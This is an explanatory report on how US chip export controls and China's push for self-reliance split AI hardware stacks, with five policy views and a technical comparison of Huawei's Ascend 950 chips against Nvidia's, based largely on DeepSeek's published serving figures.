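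Between April 2025 and November 2026 the American government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed them, then approved the stronger H200, and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years cannot count on any of these decisions lasting. That gives it a reason to prefer Huawei's accelerators even when it can legally buy better ones from Nvidia.

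## Five views on what separate stacks do to AI progress

Officials, companies and researchers hold roughly five views on what separate stacks do to AI progress. They judge the separation by different things: how fast China's models improve, how much of the world runs on American technology, whether a foreign government could switch off a hospital's computers, how much the world economy produces, or how soon AI becomes dangerous. Many have money or political office at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Huawei gains if Nvidia stays out of China, and American laboratories compete with Chinese ones for customers.

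### Controls slow the rival at little cost to the leader

Chris McGuire makes the fullest case for chip controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025, just after President Trump approved sales of the H200. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the one clear American advantage is in computing hardware. Because frontier models need exponentially more computing power as they advance, he argues, a country short of accelerators will fall behind at the frontier however good its researchers are.

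McGuire thinks China cannot easily end the shortage by itself. American rules keep Chinese chip designers out of TSMC's factories, and controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of circuits, which Nvidia last used for the A100 of 2020. Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but that takes more of the same scarce factory capacity. McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in quality and total output.

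This is why McGuire opposes the H200 sales. If Chinese laboratories want far more chips than Huawei can make, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to their computing power and takes hardly any business from Huawei. He expects large sales to help DeepSeek and others catch up with American models, and to let Chinese cloud companies build large AI data centres abroad, which he says none of them has yet done. As evidence that chips are the bottleneck, he cites DeepSeek's repeated statements that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. He saw China's refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get something better.

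The claim that the leader loses little depends on Nvidia having other customers. McGuire notes that the company can barely keep up with American demand. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described similar conditions at an investment conference on 1 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. She said cloud companies that had planned to serve customers in China were largely finding other demand, and that global demand for chips still exceeded what the industry could supply. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but her statement is easier to believe because it weakens Nvidia's argument for access to China. The claim that the leader loses little holds only while chips are scarce, because in a glut Nvidia could not replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere.

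Other defenders of controls describe them as a way to gain time. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued this in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, about a year after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He says that advancing the frontier takes more and more computing power, while reaching any given level of capability takes less over time, so a country with fewer chips can keep following without taking the lead. He expects China to build a complete chip industry eventually, and asks whether the United States should equip it to compete in the meantime.

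Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American think tank, told the same publication that the United States and its allies should use the time to extend their lead, strengthen their supply chains and shape the governance of AI. He thinks controls succeed if they make evasion costly, risky and limited in scale, and he does not expect them to stop all smuggling.

The view has support from both American parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat on the committee, Elizabeth Warren, said she had met no American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Both statements are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*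 (2026). The senators' reason is national security, which would apply whether controls set Chinese models back by months or years.

### Selling keeps the rival dependent, and refusing builds a competitor

Most people who want to sell chips to China also want the United States to lead. David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, called himself a "China hawk" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). He has since left that post and co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

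Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that China has several hundred thousand AI developers, who would rather use Nvidia's chips because of CUDA and the tools built on it. He argued that they will keep writing programs for CUDA if they can buy the previous generation of those chips. Otherwise they will write for Huawei's stack, which will bring Huawei revenue and make its stack more attractive to other developers with each new program. Sacks concluded that the United States should keep its newest chips from China but sell it older ones. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that he defended sales of the H20 on these grounds in July 2025, saying that they would blunt Huawei's efforts to win a bigger share of the world market.

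The same reasoning applies to countries that have yet to choose a supplier. In March 2026 Sacks described the decision to let the United Arab Emirates buy powerful chips as a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). He called the fear that chips sold to the Emirates would end up in China "bogus".

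Advocates of selling chips to China measure success by market share more than by a lead in model capability. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested in September 2025 that the government might track how many of the world's tokens run on the American stack, though Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes the measure as aspirational. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had argued earlier the same afternoon that selling chips to China was self-defeating even by this standard. He said the chips, including older ones, would help Chinese developers improve their models, and better models would win users for the Chinese stack. Krishnan answered that exports take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical growth.

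Amodei and Krishnan were in effect disagreeing about whether Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips in addition to Huawei's or instead of them. If a company buys an Nvidia chip on top of everything Huawei can deliver, China gains computing power and Huawei loses nothing, but if the chip replaces one of Huawei's, Huawei loses a customer and China's total computing power barely changes. Which happens depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and the answer could be different in 2028 from what it was in 2025.

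The case for selling chips to China did not adequately account for the Chinese government's ability to refuse them. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips". According to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, he attributed the rejection to a wish for "semiconductor independence" and seemed unsure whether the strategy would work.

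Some licensed chips later reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, but it has since stopped those shipments and left Chinese data centres out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The sales support Sacks's premise that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware, but give less support to his conclusion, because Beijing kept pressing those companies to buy from Huawei.

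Jensen Huang's position changed during 2026. In 2025 he told CNN that it ultimately did not matter who reached advanced AI first, as quoted in Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, in a scandal over his private life that also raised questions about chip smuggling. According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, his view at that point was that America should not restrict China's access to its chips. Kress, standing in for him, announced the end of H200 sales to China on 17 November.

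Huang returned to his job after 11 days and now takes a more moderate position. In his statement to House committees on 1 December, printed in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he kept his main argument that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and develop rival standards. He compared this risk with 5G telephone networks, where he believes the United States ceded leadership to China. But he added that the government should not permit every sale, that national security must set the limits, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country.

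Two days later, Huang (2026) gave the Senate a shorter text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, which omits the sentence on Huawei but keeps the principle that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. Nvidia had already said on 30 November that it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities. It also backed legislation to strengthen the legal basis for the rule on remote access. Nvidia therefore still holds that restrictions help Huawei, but it no longer publicly pushes for the sales to China that this view would support. The change may not last, because Nvidia is under investigation by Congress and has reasons to be tactful.

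### A stack of one's own is worth its inefficiency

Advocates of self-reliance in China and Europe accept that a domestic stack may be worse or dearer than an imported one. They see the extra cost as insurance. A foreign government can order its companies to stop supplying chips, software or cloud services, and a country without a substitute would then suffer a large and sudden loss. In its simplest form, the argument is that a domestic stack is worth having if

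c < p × L

where c is what the stack costs each year beyond the imported alternative, p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, and L is the loss that a cut-off would cause. The stack does not have to be good, only good enough to reduce L substantially. It may also reduce p, since nobody gains much by threatening to withhold a product that the other side can replace.

Chinese leaders made this argument before the 2022 chip controls. In April 2016 Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. Two years later the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. It recovered only because Washington lifted the ban. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build a system of AI hardware and software under its own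 control.

A commentary from early December 2026 in the state-run Global Times describes the move to domestic chips as the result of a decade of planning, which American controls only accelerated. The author writes that China now has a computing stack that "does not need Nvidia's nod to improve", and cites the software DeepSeek published that week for serving models on Huawei's chips. The author acknowledges that domestic chips trail Nvidia's in peak performance and software, and that the new American rule on remote access may disrupt the release of some models, but expects China's large market to close the gap with Nvidia because chipmakers learn from every training run on their chips.

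The paper has reason to present a forced change as a choice. Xi's 2016 speech supports its claim that the policy is old. The behaviour of Chinese companies supports it less well, because they kept buying Nvidia's chips for as long as they could, and officials had to press them to stop. The state considered independence worth the extra cost, but the companies apparently did not yet, since they pay that cost themselves while the whole country benefits.

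Huawei is an exception, since it earns money from self-reliance. According to The Cipher Brief, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he had become less worried about making advanced chips in China. Ren also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency across most of the semiconductor industry by 2028. Rasser thinks this goal is achievable for older types of chips and packaging, but not for the advanced chips that AI needs.

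Europeans usually worry most about depending on suppliers in the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that Europe faced a world in which "dependencies are ruthlessly weaponised", and called for European independence. Advocates of digital sovereignty often cite the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied ever suspending its services to the court. Many European officials cared less about the denial than about learning that such a cutoff was possible.

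In March 2025 dozens of European companies, including several that compete with American cloud providers, also signed an open letter asking the Commission for "sovereign" infrastructure and for public buyers to favour European suppliers. The Commission's cloud bill of June 2026 partly meets these requests for the most sensitive public uses. But Europe's ambitions are much smaller than China's. A French or German official can reason that Washington is unlikely to cut off an ally, which makes p low, and pay for independence only where L is very high, as in defence or health records. China has already been cut off and pays for independence in almost every area.

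### Division costs everyone in output and innovation

Economists at international organisations usually treat separate AI stacks as one case of a general problem. Barriers that divide a market can leave any industry with worse suppliers, duplicated fixed costs and a weaker exchange of ideas. These economists conclude that a divided world will produce and invent less than an open one.

A simple calculation shows who loses most. Suppose that creating a stack costs F and that serving each of N users costs c. One stack for the whole world then costs F + cN, and two stacks cost 2F + cN. In a bloc with a share s of the users, the fixed cost per user is

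F / (s × N)

For a bloc with a fifth of the world's users, s is 0.2, and each user pays five times as much of the fixed cost as in a single market. Separation therefore raises the cost per user most in small markets. The calculation leaves out any benefit from competition and assumes that each bloc builds a complete stack, which Europe does not intend to do.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* applied this reasoning in January 2023. It warned that barriers to the spread of technology would add to the damage from trade barriers, and that poorer countries would suffer because they rely on knowledge from richer ones. In a 2022 working paper for the World Trade Organization (WTO), Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modelled how companies learn from the goods they buy from abroad. In their model, a country that switches to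 less advanced suppliers pays more today and learns less, so its productivity grows more slowly afterwards. The 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, disputed the insurance argument. It concluded that bringing production home would reduce output without reliably making economies more stable, because a country that depends on its own factories is exposed to disruptions at home.

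Trade bodies make similar arguments, though they have more at stake. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, asked the government to hold off on further restrictions. It argued that broad, unilateral controls could weaken American companies, disrupt supply chains and provoke Chinese retaliation. Its members sell chips in China and spend part of the revenue on research, so they have both an interest in the matter and some knowledge of it.

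China's government makes this argument while pursuing self-reliance. The premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Li can consistently want an open world while preparing for a closed one, but each step China takes to prepare makes a closed world more likely.

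Most of the economists' models cover whole economies, and few deal specifically with AI. They may also leave out innovation prompted by scarcity. The Cipher Brief cites reporting that Chinese start-ups responded to the controls by concentrating on efficiency and pooling their resources. DeepSeek then published many of its methods, which developers in the United States could also use. If scarcity in one bloc produces ideas that spread to the other, those ideas offset part of the loss from separation. The offset is smaller if the blocs also stop sharing research.

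### What matters is the pace of dangerous capabilities

Many people who work on the risks of AI do not consider faster progress good in itself. They focus on how soon models will be able to help build weapons, attack computer networks on a large scale or act outside human control, and whether safety research and laws will be ready by then. They disagree about whether separate stacks raise or lower these risks.

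Some believe that rivalry makes AI development more dangerous. A developer who fears being overtaken has less time for testing, and a government that fears the same is reluctant to regulate. Separate stacks give the two sides fewer common suppliers, customers and researchers, and so fewer reasons to trust each other. Dangerous capabilities then arrive earlier, with no agreement on how to handle them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, published an open letter criticizing an "out-of-control race" among AI laboratories and asking them to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed it, later wrote *An open letter to David Sacks*, which urges the United States to consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war.

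Woodhouse is more suspicious of the motives involved. He writes that technology companies have invoked China against regulation ever since ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen presented Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI and offered a plan that Woodhouse reads as mostly a demand not to regulate. OpenAI later asked for relief from American state laws, arguing in part that Chinese developers did not have to obey them. Woodhouse also finds it odd that Sacks warned of China overtaking the United States but still wanted to sell Nvidia's chips to China. These examples suggest that some of the pressure to hurry comes from people who would dislike regulation anyway, though they do not prove that the race is imaginary.

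Others think that limiting access to computing power gains time. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies could slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so he benefits if they are short of chips. Senator Warren has no such interest but shares both aims. At the December hearing, she called for keeping chips from the Chinese military and reining in the "unlimited development" of AI at home.

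The buffer has value only if the leader uses it. Controls on China do not delay a dangerous model that an American laboratory builds first. If American companies keep going just as fast when their lead grows, the first dangerous model arrives on the same date, and the controls delay only the second, built by a Chinese laboratory. That delay still matters to people who mainly fear misuse by the Chinese state, but it matters much less to those who fear losing control of AI, whoever builds it.

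Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic unless development stops, belong to the second group. In November 2025 they proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and place large collections of AI chips under monitoring. A split complicates this plan. Inspectors can count advanced chips fairly easily as long as almost all of them pass through a handful of companies such as TSMC, but a second supply chain inside China would be harder for outsiders to watch. Someone who wants a treaty might therefore regret controls that encourage China to build one, even if those controls slow Chinese laboratories in the meantime.

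### Which views can be true together

Even if American controls slow China's models, China may still be right to build its own stack. Evidence of a slowdown strengthens the case for one, because the more Chinese laboratories struggle without Nvidia, the more China gains by not depending on it. McGuire and the Global Times have little reason to disagree about why China wants Huawei's chips, though they do disagree about how good those chips will become.

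Defenders of controls and advocates of selling disagree partly because they are thinking about different lengths of time. Controls could hold China back for five years but leave it with a stronger chip industry in fifteen. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage soon will accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects a long commercial contest, as Huang's comparison with 5G implies, will not. The two sides disagree about finished chips, but both can support controls on the machines that make them. Sanders calls enforcing those machine controls the most important step, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, promised to close loopholes in them.

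The case for selling chips to China is hardest to reconcile with Chinese self-reliance. If Beijing wants independence whatever Washington offers, sales won't keep China dependent for long. Rasser concedes that a technologically independent China poses a greater risk of strategic surprise, but he thinks it unrealistic that the West could have kept China dependent indefinitely. An advocate of selling can still reply that each chip Nvidia sells delays Huawei a little, as long as Chinese officials let companies buy it.

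Almost everyone can accept the economists' claim that division does economic harm and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. A policy that makes both blocs poorer can widen the lead of one over the other. People worried about dangerous capabilities may even welcome some of the lost innovation, because the delay gives safety research time to catch up.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to value, and no measurement will settle it. The rest turns on six questions of fact:

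- How much less useful computation does the Chinese stack yield than the American one for the same money, electricity and labour?
- How much computing power can China produce with its own chips, and how much can it add by buying, renting or smuggling foreign ones?
- Does a shortage of computing power slow the improvement of a bloc's models, or can better algorithms make up for it?
- What do separate clouds and separate rules on data and models cost the companies that have to work with them?
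- Does the leading bloc slow down because it loses customers and foreign ideas, or speed up because it has a rival?
- Which companies and countries can still afford to compete at the frontier once the stacks are separate?

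## How Chinese chips and software compare with Nvidia's

The size of Nvidia's lead over Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, depends heavily on the task. Nvidia's best chips of 2026 are rated to do four to nine times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's. The difference was less than threefold in DeepSeek's live service, but it is probably eightfold or more in training a large model.

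### Single chips on paper

In a December 2025 essay, McGuire compared the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, measured by total processing performance (TPP), and McGuire expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He also noted that the Ascend 950 chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

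Huawei has since released both versions of the 950. The 950PR, for prefill, went on sale in March 2026. The 950DT, for decode and training, has faster memory. Huawei had planned it for the fourth quarter, but TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported in June that Huawei had moved it up to August, and the chip reached Huawei's cloud that month. The table gives peak arithmetic speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations a second.

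| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | 4-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no native 8-bit floating point | none | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1 planned | 1.56 (2 planned) | 1.4 (1.6 planned) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.80 to 1.03 | 1.56 to 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | none | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |

McGuire was right that TPP would fall. The 910C's TPP is about 12,700, or 80 per cent of the H200's, while the 950DT's is between 6,400 and 8,300, depending on which published figures are used. The lower figure may describe a weaker grade of the chip, since Huawei sells its chips in several grades. It is 22 per cent below the higher figure, and the first 950PR card fell short of Huawei's roadmap by the same proportion.

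Epoch AI attributes the fall to Huawei's decision to use smaller pieces of silicon. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 contains two of about 400. A smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC's less advanced factories.

The 950 is nevertheless better than the 910C at some work. It directly supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which current models increasingly use because they require less memory and arithmetic. DeepSeek had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on the 910C. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so it doesn't capture the benefit of supporting shorter formats.

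Nvidia's B200 is 4.4 to 5.6 times as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic, close to McGuire's estimate. The gap is larger in 4-bit arithmetic, where Epoch AI puts Nvidia's newer B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS, which is 6.75 times Huawei's planned figure for the 950 and 8.7 times what the first card delivered. Epoch AI expects the gap in specifications to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which agrees with McGuire's forecast, but both forecasts assume that Nvidia keeps to its plans. Nvidia's densest racks planned for 2027 have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and the company is reducing the memory specification of its next flagship because memory is scarce and expensive.

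Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's individual chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, so most of the planned gains have to come from putting more silicon into each package. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030.

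Memory is the other weak point. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI doubts this, because the memory sits too far from the processors in a purported photograph of the chip, and suspects it is closer to the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. The 950PR is designed for prefill, which tolerates slow memory fairly well, so the choice makes sense. Huawei's headline speed comparison is selective, though. It advertised the 950PR as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in 4-bit arithmetic, but TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer* notes that the H20 has no native support for that format. The H20's memory is nearly three times as fast as the 950PR's.

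### Systems of many chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine, whereas Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 chips in a single rack. At 12,700 TPP per chip, the Huawei system reaches about 4.9 million TPP. Nvidia's system, using B200 chips with about 36,000 TPP each, reaches about 2.6 million. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged Huawei's system more advanced than Nvidia's in some respects and said its advantage lay in networking, optics and software.

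Huawei's approach uses more parts and more power than Nvidia's. Nvidia connects the chips within its rack with copper cable. Huawei uses optical fibre, which requires 14 transceivers per chip, or more than 5,000 per system, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Each chip's connection is also slower, at 0.4 terabytes a second compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's current racks.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. In CloudMatrix and in Nvidia's racks, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in groups of 64 within groups of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips may be congested. A mixture-of-experts model may still run well if software keeps most of its traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how fast data can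 cross the whole system, so Epoch AI withholds judgement on how competitive the system is.

In November 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said customers had installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. He added that the 950DT systems, which are mainly for training, were still in testing and were due to ship in volume around the end of the year, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*.

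### What DeepSeek measured in its own service

DeepSeek has published the most detailed evidence from real use. On 1 December 2026 it added the code for serving V4.1 Flash on Ascend to its public repository, DeepInfer, and released operating figures for the 950DT and an unnamed competitor. DeepInfer supports no Nvidia chips older than Blackwell, and observers generally take the competitor to be a B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

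| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell-class chip | Ascend relative to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens a second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode throughput per chip | – | – | 42% |
| Output speed for one user, tokens a second | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $17.6 | $47.5 | 37% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |

DeepSeek calculated revenue by applying its off-peak prices to the tokens each chip handled. The prices are the same for both chips, so revenue combines prefill and decode into one figure, though it does not measure profit. The revenue ratio of 37 per cent lies between the ratios for prefill and decode.

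The figures cover about two hours of live traffic during the busy afternoon of 1 December, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The average input was 98,000 tokens, far longer than a typical chatbot question, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of it from earlier requests, such as previous turns in the same conversation. Only about 2,700 tokens were new. At the measured rates, these take an Ascend about 0.1 seconds of work and the Nvidia chip 0.04. Processing all 98,000 tokens afresh would take 3.8 and 1.3 seconds respectively. A service with less repetition would spend more time on prefill, where Huawei is weakest.

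No independent party has checked DeepSeek's measurements. Other companies can run the code, but according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a complete online service also needs a system for storing processed input, a load balancer and other components that are not in the repository. DeepSeek depends on Huawei for chips, so it has a reason to make them look good, but Huawei's chip performs worse on every measure DeepSeek published, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek deliberately favored it.

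Cunningham (2026) had calculated a similar result some months earlier in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. He modelled the inference throughput of Nvidia's GB300, which is newer than the B200, as 2.9 to 3.3 times that of a 950DT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that one Blackwell chip was worth about four of Huawei's.

### Why decode suffers less than prefill

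For each step of its work, a chip has to read data from memory and do arithmetic on it. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

t ≥ max(F / C, M / W)

Here F is the number of operations, C is the chip's peak rate of computation, M is the number of bytes it has to read and W is its memory bandwidth. The B200 should be up to 5.6 times as fast as the 950DT when computation limits the speed, but only twice as fast when memory bandwidth does, because the B200 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT has 4.

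Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits the chip's speed depends on how many tokens it processes together. For each 8-bit weight, which takes up one byte, the chip does two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A batch of n tokens therefore requires 2n operations per byte of weights read. In the time it takes to read one byte, the 950DT can do about 200 operations and the B200 about 560, so arithmetic becomes the limit above roughly 100 tokens on the 950DT and 280 on the B200.

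Prefill processes thousands of tokens together and is well above both thresholds. In decode, each user contributes only one or a few tokens at a time, and the chip must also read each user's stored conversation separately. Much of the B200's extra arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused during decode.

The decode results match this account. The 950DT runs at 42 per cent of the Nvidia chip's speed, a gap of 2.4 times, which is much nearer to 2 than to 5.6. In prefill the gap is 3 times, whereas the account might lead one to expect more than 5. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributed article based on DeepSeek's documentation, suggests that the B200 does not use all its arithmetic capacity in prefill either, because DeepSeek arranges the work to reduce waiting and communication between chips.

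The TMTPost article also includes values read off benchmark charts in the repository. These values come from controlled decode tests with 64 chips and inputs of about 130,000 tokens, and are separate from the live figures.

| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens a second | B200, tokens a second | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
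| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users per chip, the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same throughput, even though the B200's memory is twice as fast. Fixed delays, such as scheduling and communication between chips, probably take up most of the time. As more users share a chip, the B200 still has spare computing capacity, while the 950DT runs out. At 256 users, the 950DT's throughput is well below half of the B200's, a larger gap than the difference in memory speed alone would explain.

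The Ascend 950DT is 93 per cent as fast as Nvidia's B200 under conditions that would make a service too expensive to operate. Each user of DeepSeek's live service received 138 tokens a second, close to the benchmark speed at 64 users per chip, where the 950DT is 47 per cent as fast as the B200. TMTPost infers that DeepSeek operates near that level, though DeepSeek has not disclosed how many users it serves per chip.

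Software accounts for much of Huawei's recent improvement. Before DeepSeek's latest changes, a 950DT produced 2,469 tokens a second in decode. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek raised this to about 6,800 by spreading the model's experts over more cards and improving its communication and attention code. The chip was the same, so mid-2026 estimates of Huawei's performance may already be too low. Gains are unlikely to continue at this rate, because software can only recover wasted chip capacity.

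### The gap per dollar and per kilowatt-hour

A buyer cares less about how many chips a job needs than about what the job costs. The difference per dollar is

gap per dollar = gap per chip × (price of Huawei's chip / price of Nvidia's chip)

In DeepSeek's service, the Nvidia chip delivered 2.7 times as much inference as Huawei's 950DT (47.5 / 17.6). If a 950DT costs $37,500 and the Nvidia chip $50,000, including each chip's share of the server, a company that buys Huawei's chips pays about twice as much for the same inference capacity (2.7 × 0.75).

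These prices are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek published no purchase prices, energy use or maintenance costs. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. If that price ratio also held for the chips in DeepSeek's comparison, the gap would shrink to a factor of 1.35. It would close if Huawei's price were 37 per cent of Nvidia's. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the 950DT already equals the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar.

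Electricity requires a similar calculation, with power in place of price. Cunningham estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems, with about 16,000 chips, draw around 23 megawatts, or 1.43 kilowatts a chip including the network. Nvidia's GB200 rack draws about 130 kilowatts for its 72 chips, or 1.8 each. If a 950DT system uses as much power per chip as CloudMatrix, the electricity needed for the same inference work is

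2.7 × 1.43 / 1.8 ≈ 2.1

times as much on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's.

The true figure may be lower, since CloudMatrix uses the older 910C. The Russian technology site CNews reports that the 950PR card draws about 600 watts, roughly half of what Nvidia allows for a chip in the GB200. If the 950DT draws about the same, the factor falls to 1.35, ignoring the network. In Cunningham's own model, the 950DT uses the same energy per token as the GB300, and the 910C uses about three times as much. A range from parity to about double is reasonable for the 950DT until someone measures a whole system. Patel and colleagues found a larger difference in raw arithmetic for the previous generation, where Nvidia's rack delivered 2.6 times as much per watt as CloudMatrix.

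The extra electricity makes little difference to the total bill. Over five years of continuous use, Huawei's $37,500 chip costs 86 cents an hour and Nvidia's $50,000 chip costs $1.14. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about 11 cents an hour for Huawei's chip and 14 cents for Nvidia's, which raises Nvidia's advantage per dollar from 2.02 times to 2.04 times. Power matters more as a physical limit, because a site with a fixed grid connection can do perhaps half as much inference with Huawei's chips as with Nvidia's.

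A service can still be profitable on the less efficient chip. World Journal reports an estimate by Tenny Song, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80 per cent on V4.1 Flash when it runs on the 950DT. With revenue of $17.6 an hour per chip, that margin implies costs of about $3.50 an hour. This is well above the dollar or so for the chip and electricity in the example, which leaves out staff, buildings and idle hours. Song treats 80 per cent as an upper benchmark and warns that DeepSeek may pay less for Huawei's chips than its competitors do. The bank puts the current inference margins of two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, at about 30 per cent.

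### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

A company that switches to Ascend also has to pay engineers to rewrite or retune kernels for it. The kernel libraries that DeepSeek adapted and released on 30 September 2026 give an idea of how much of this work a large model needs. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, and FlashMLA handles attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSelect picks the highest-scoring items from a list, and TileKernels covers many smaller operations.

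Communication between chips needs separate work. DeepSeek's DeepEP library sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and collects the results. It can rely on fast links within a rack on Nvidia's hardware, but it has to suit a much larger optical network on Huawei's.

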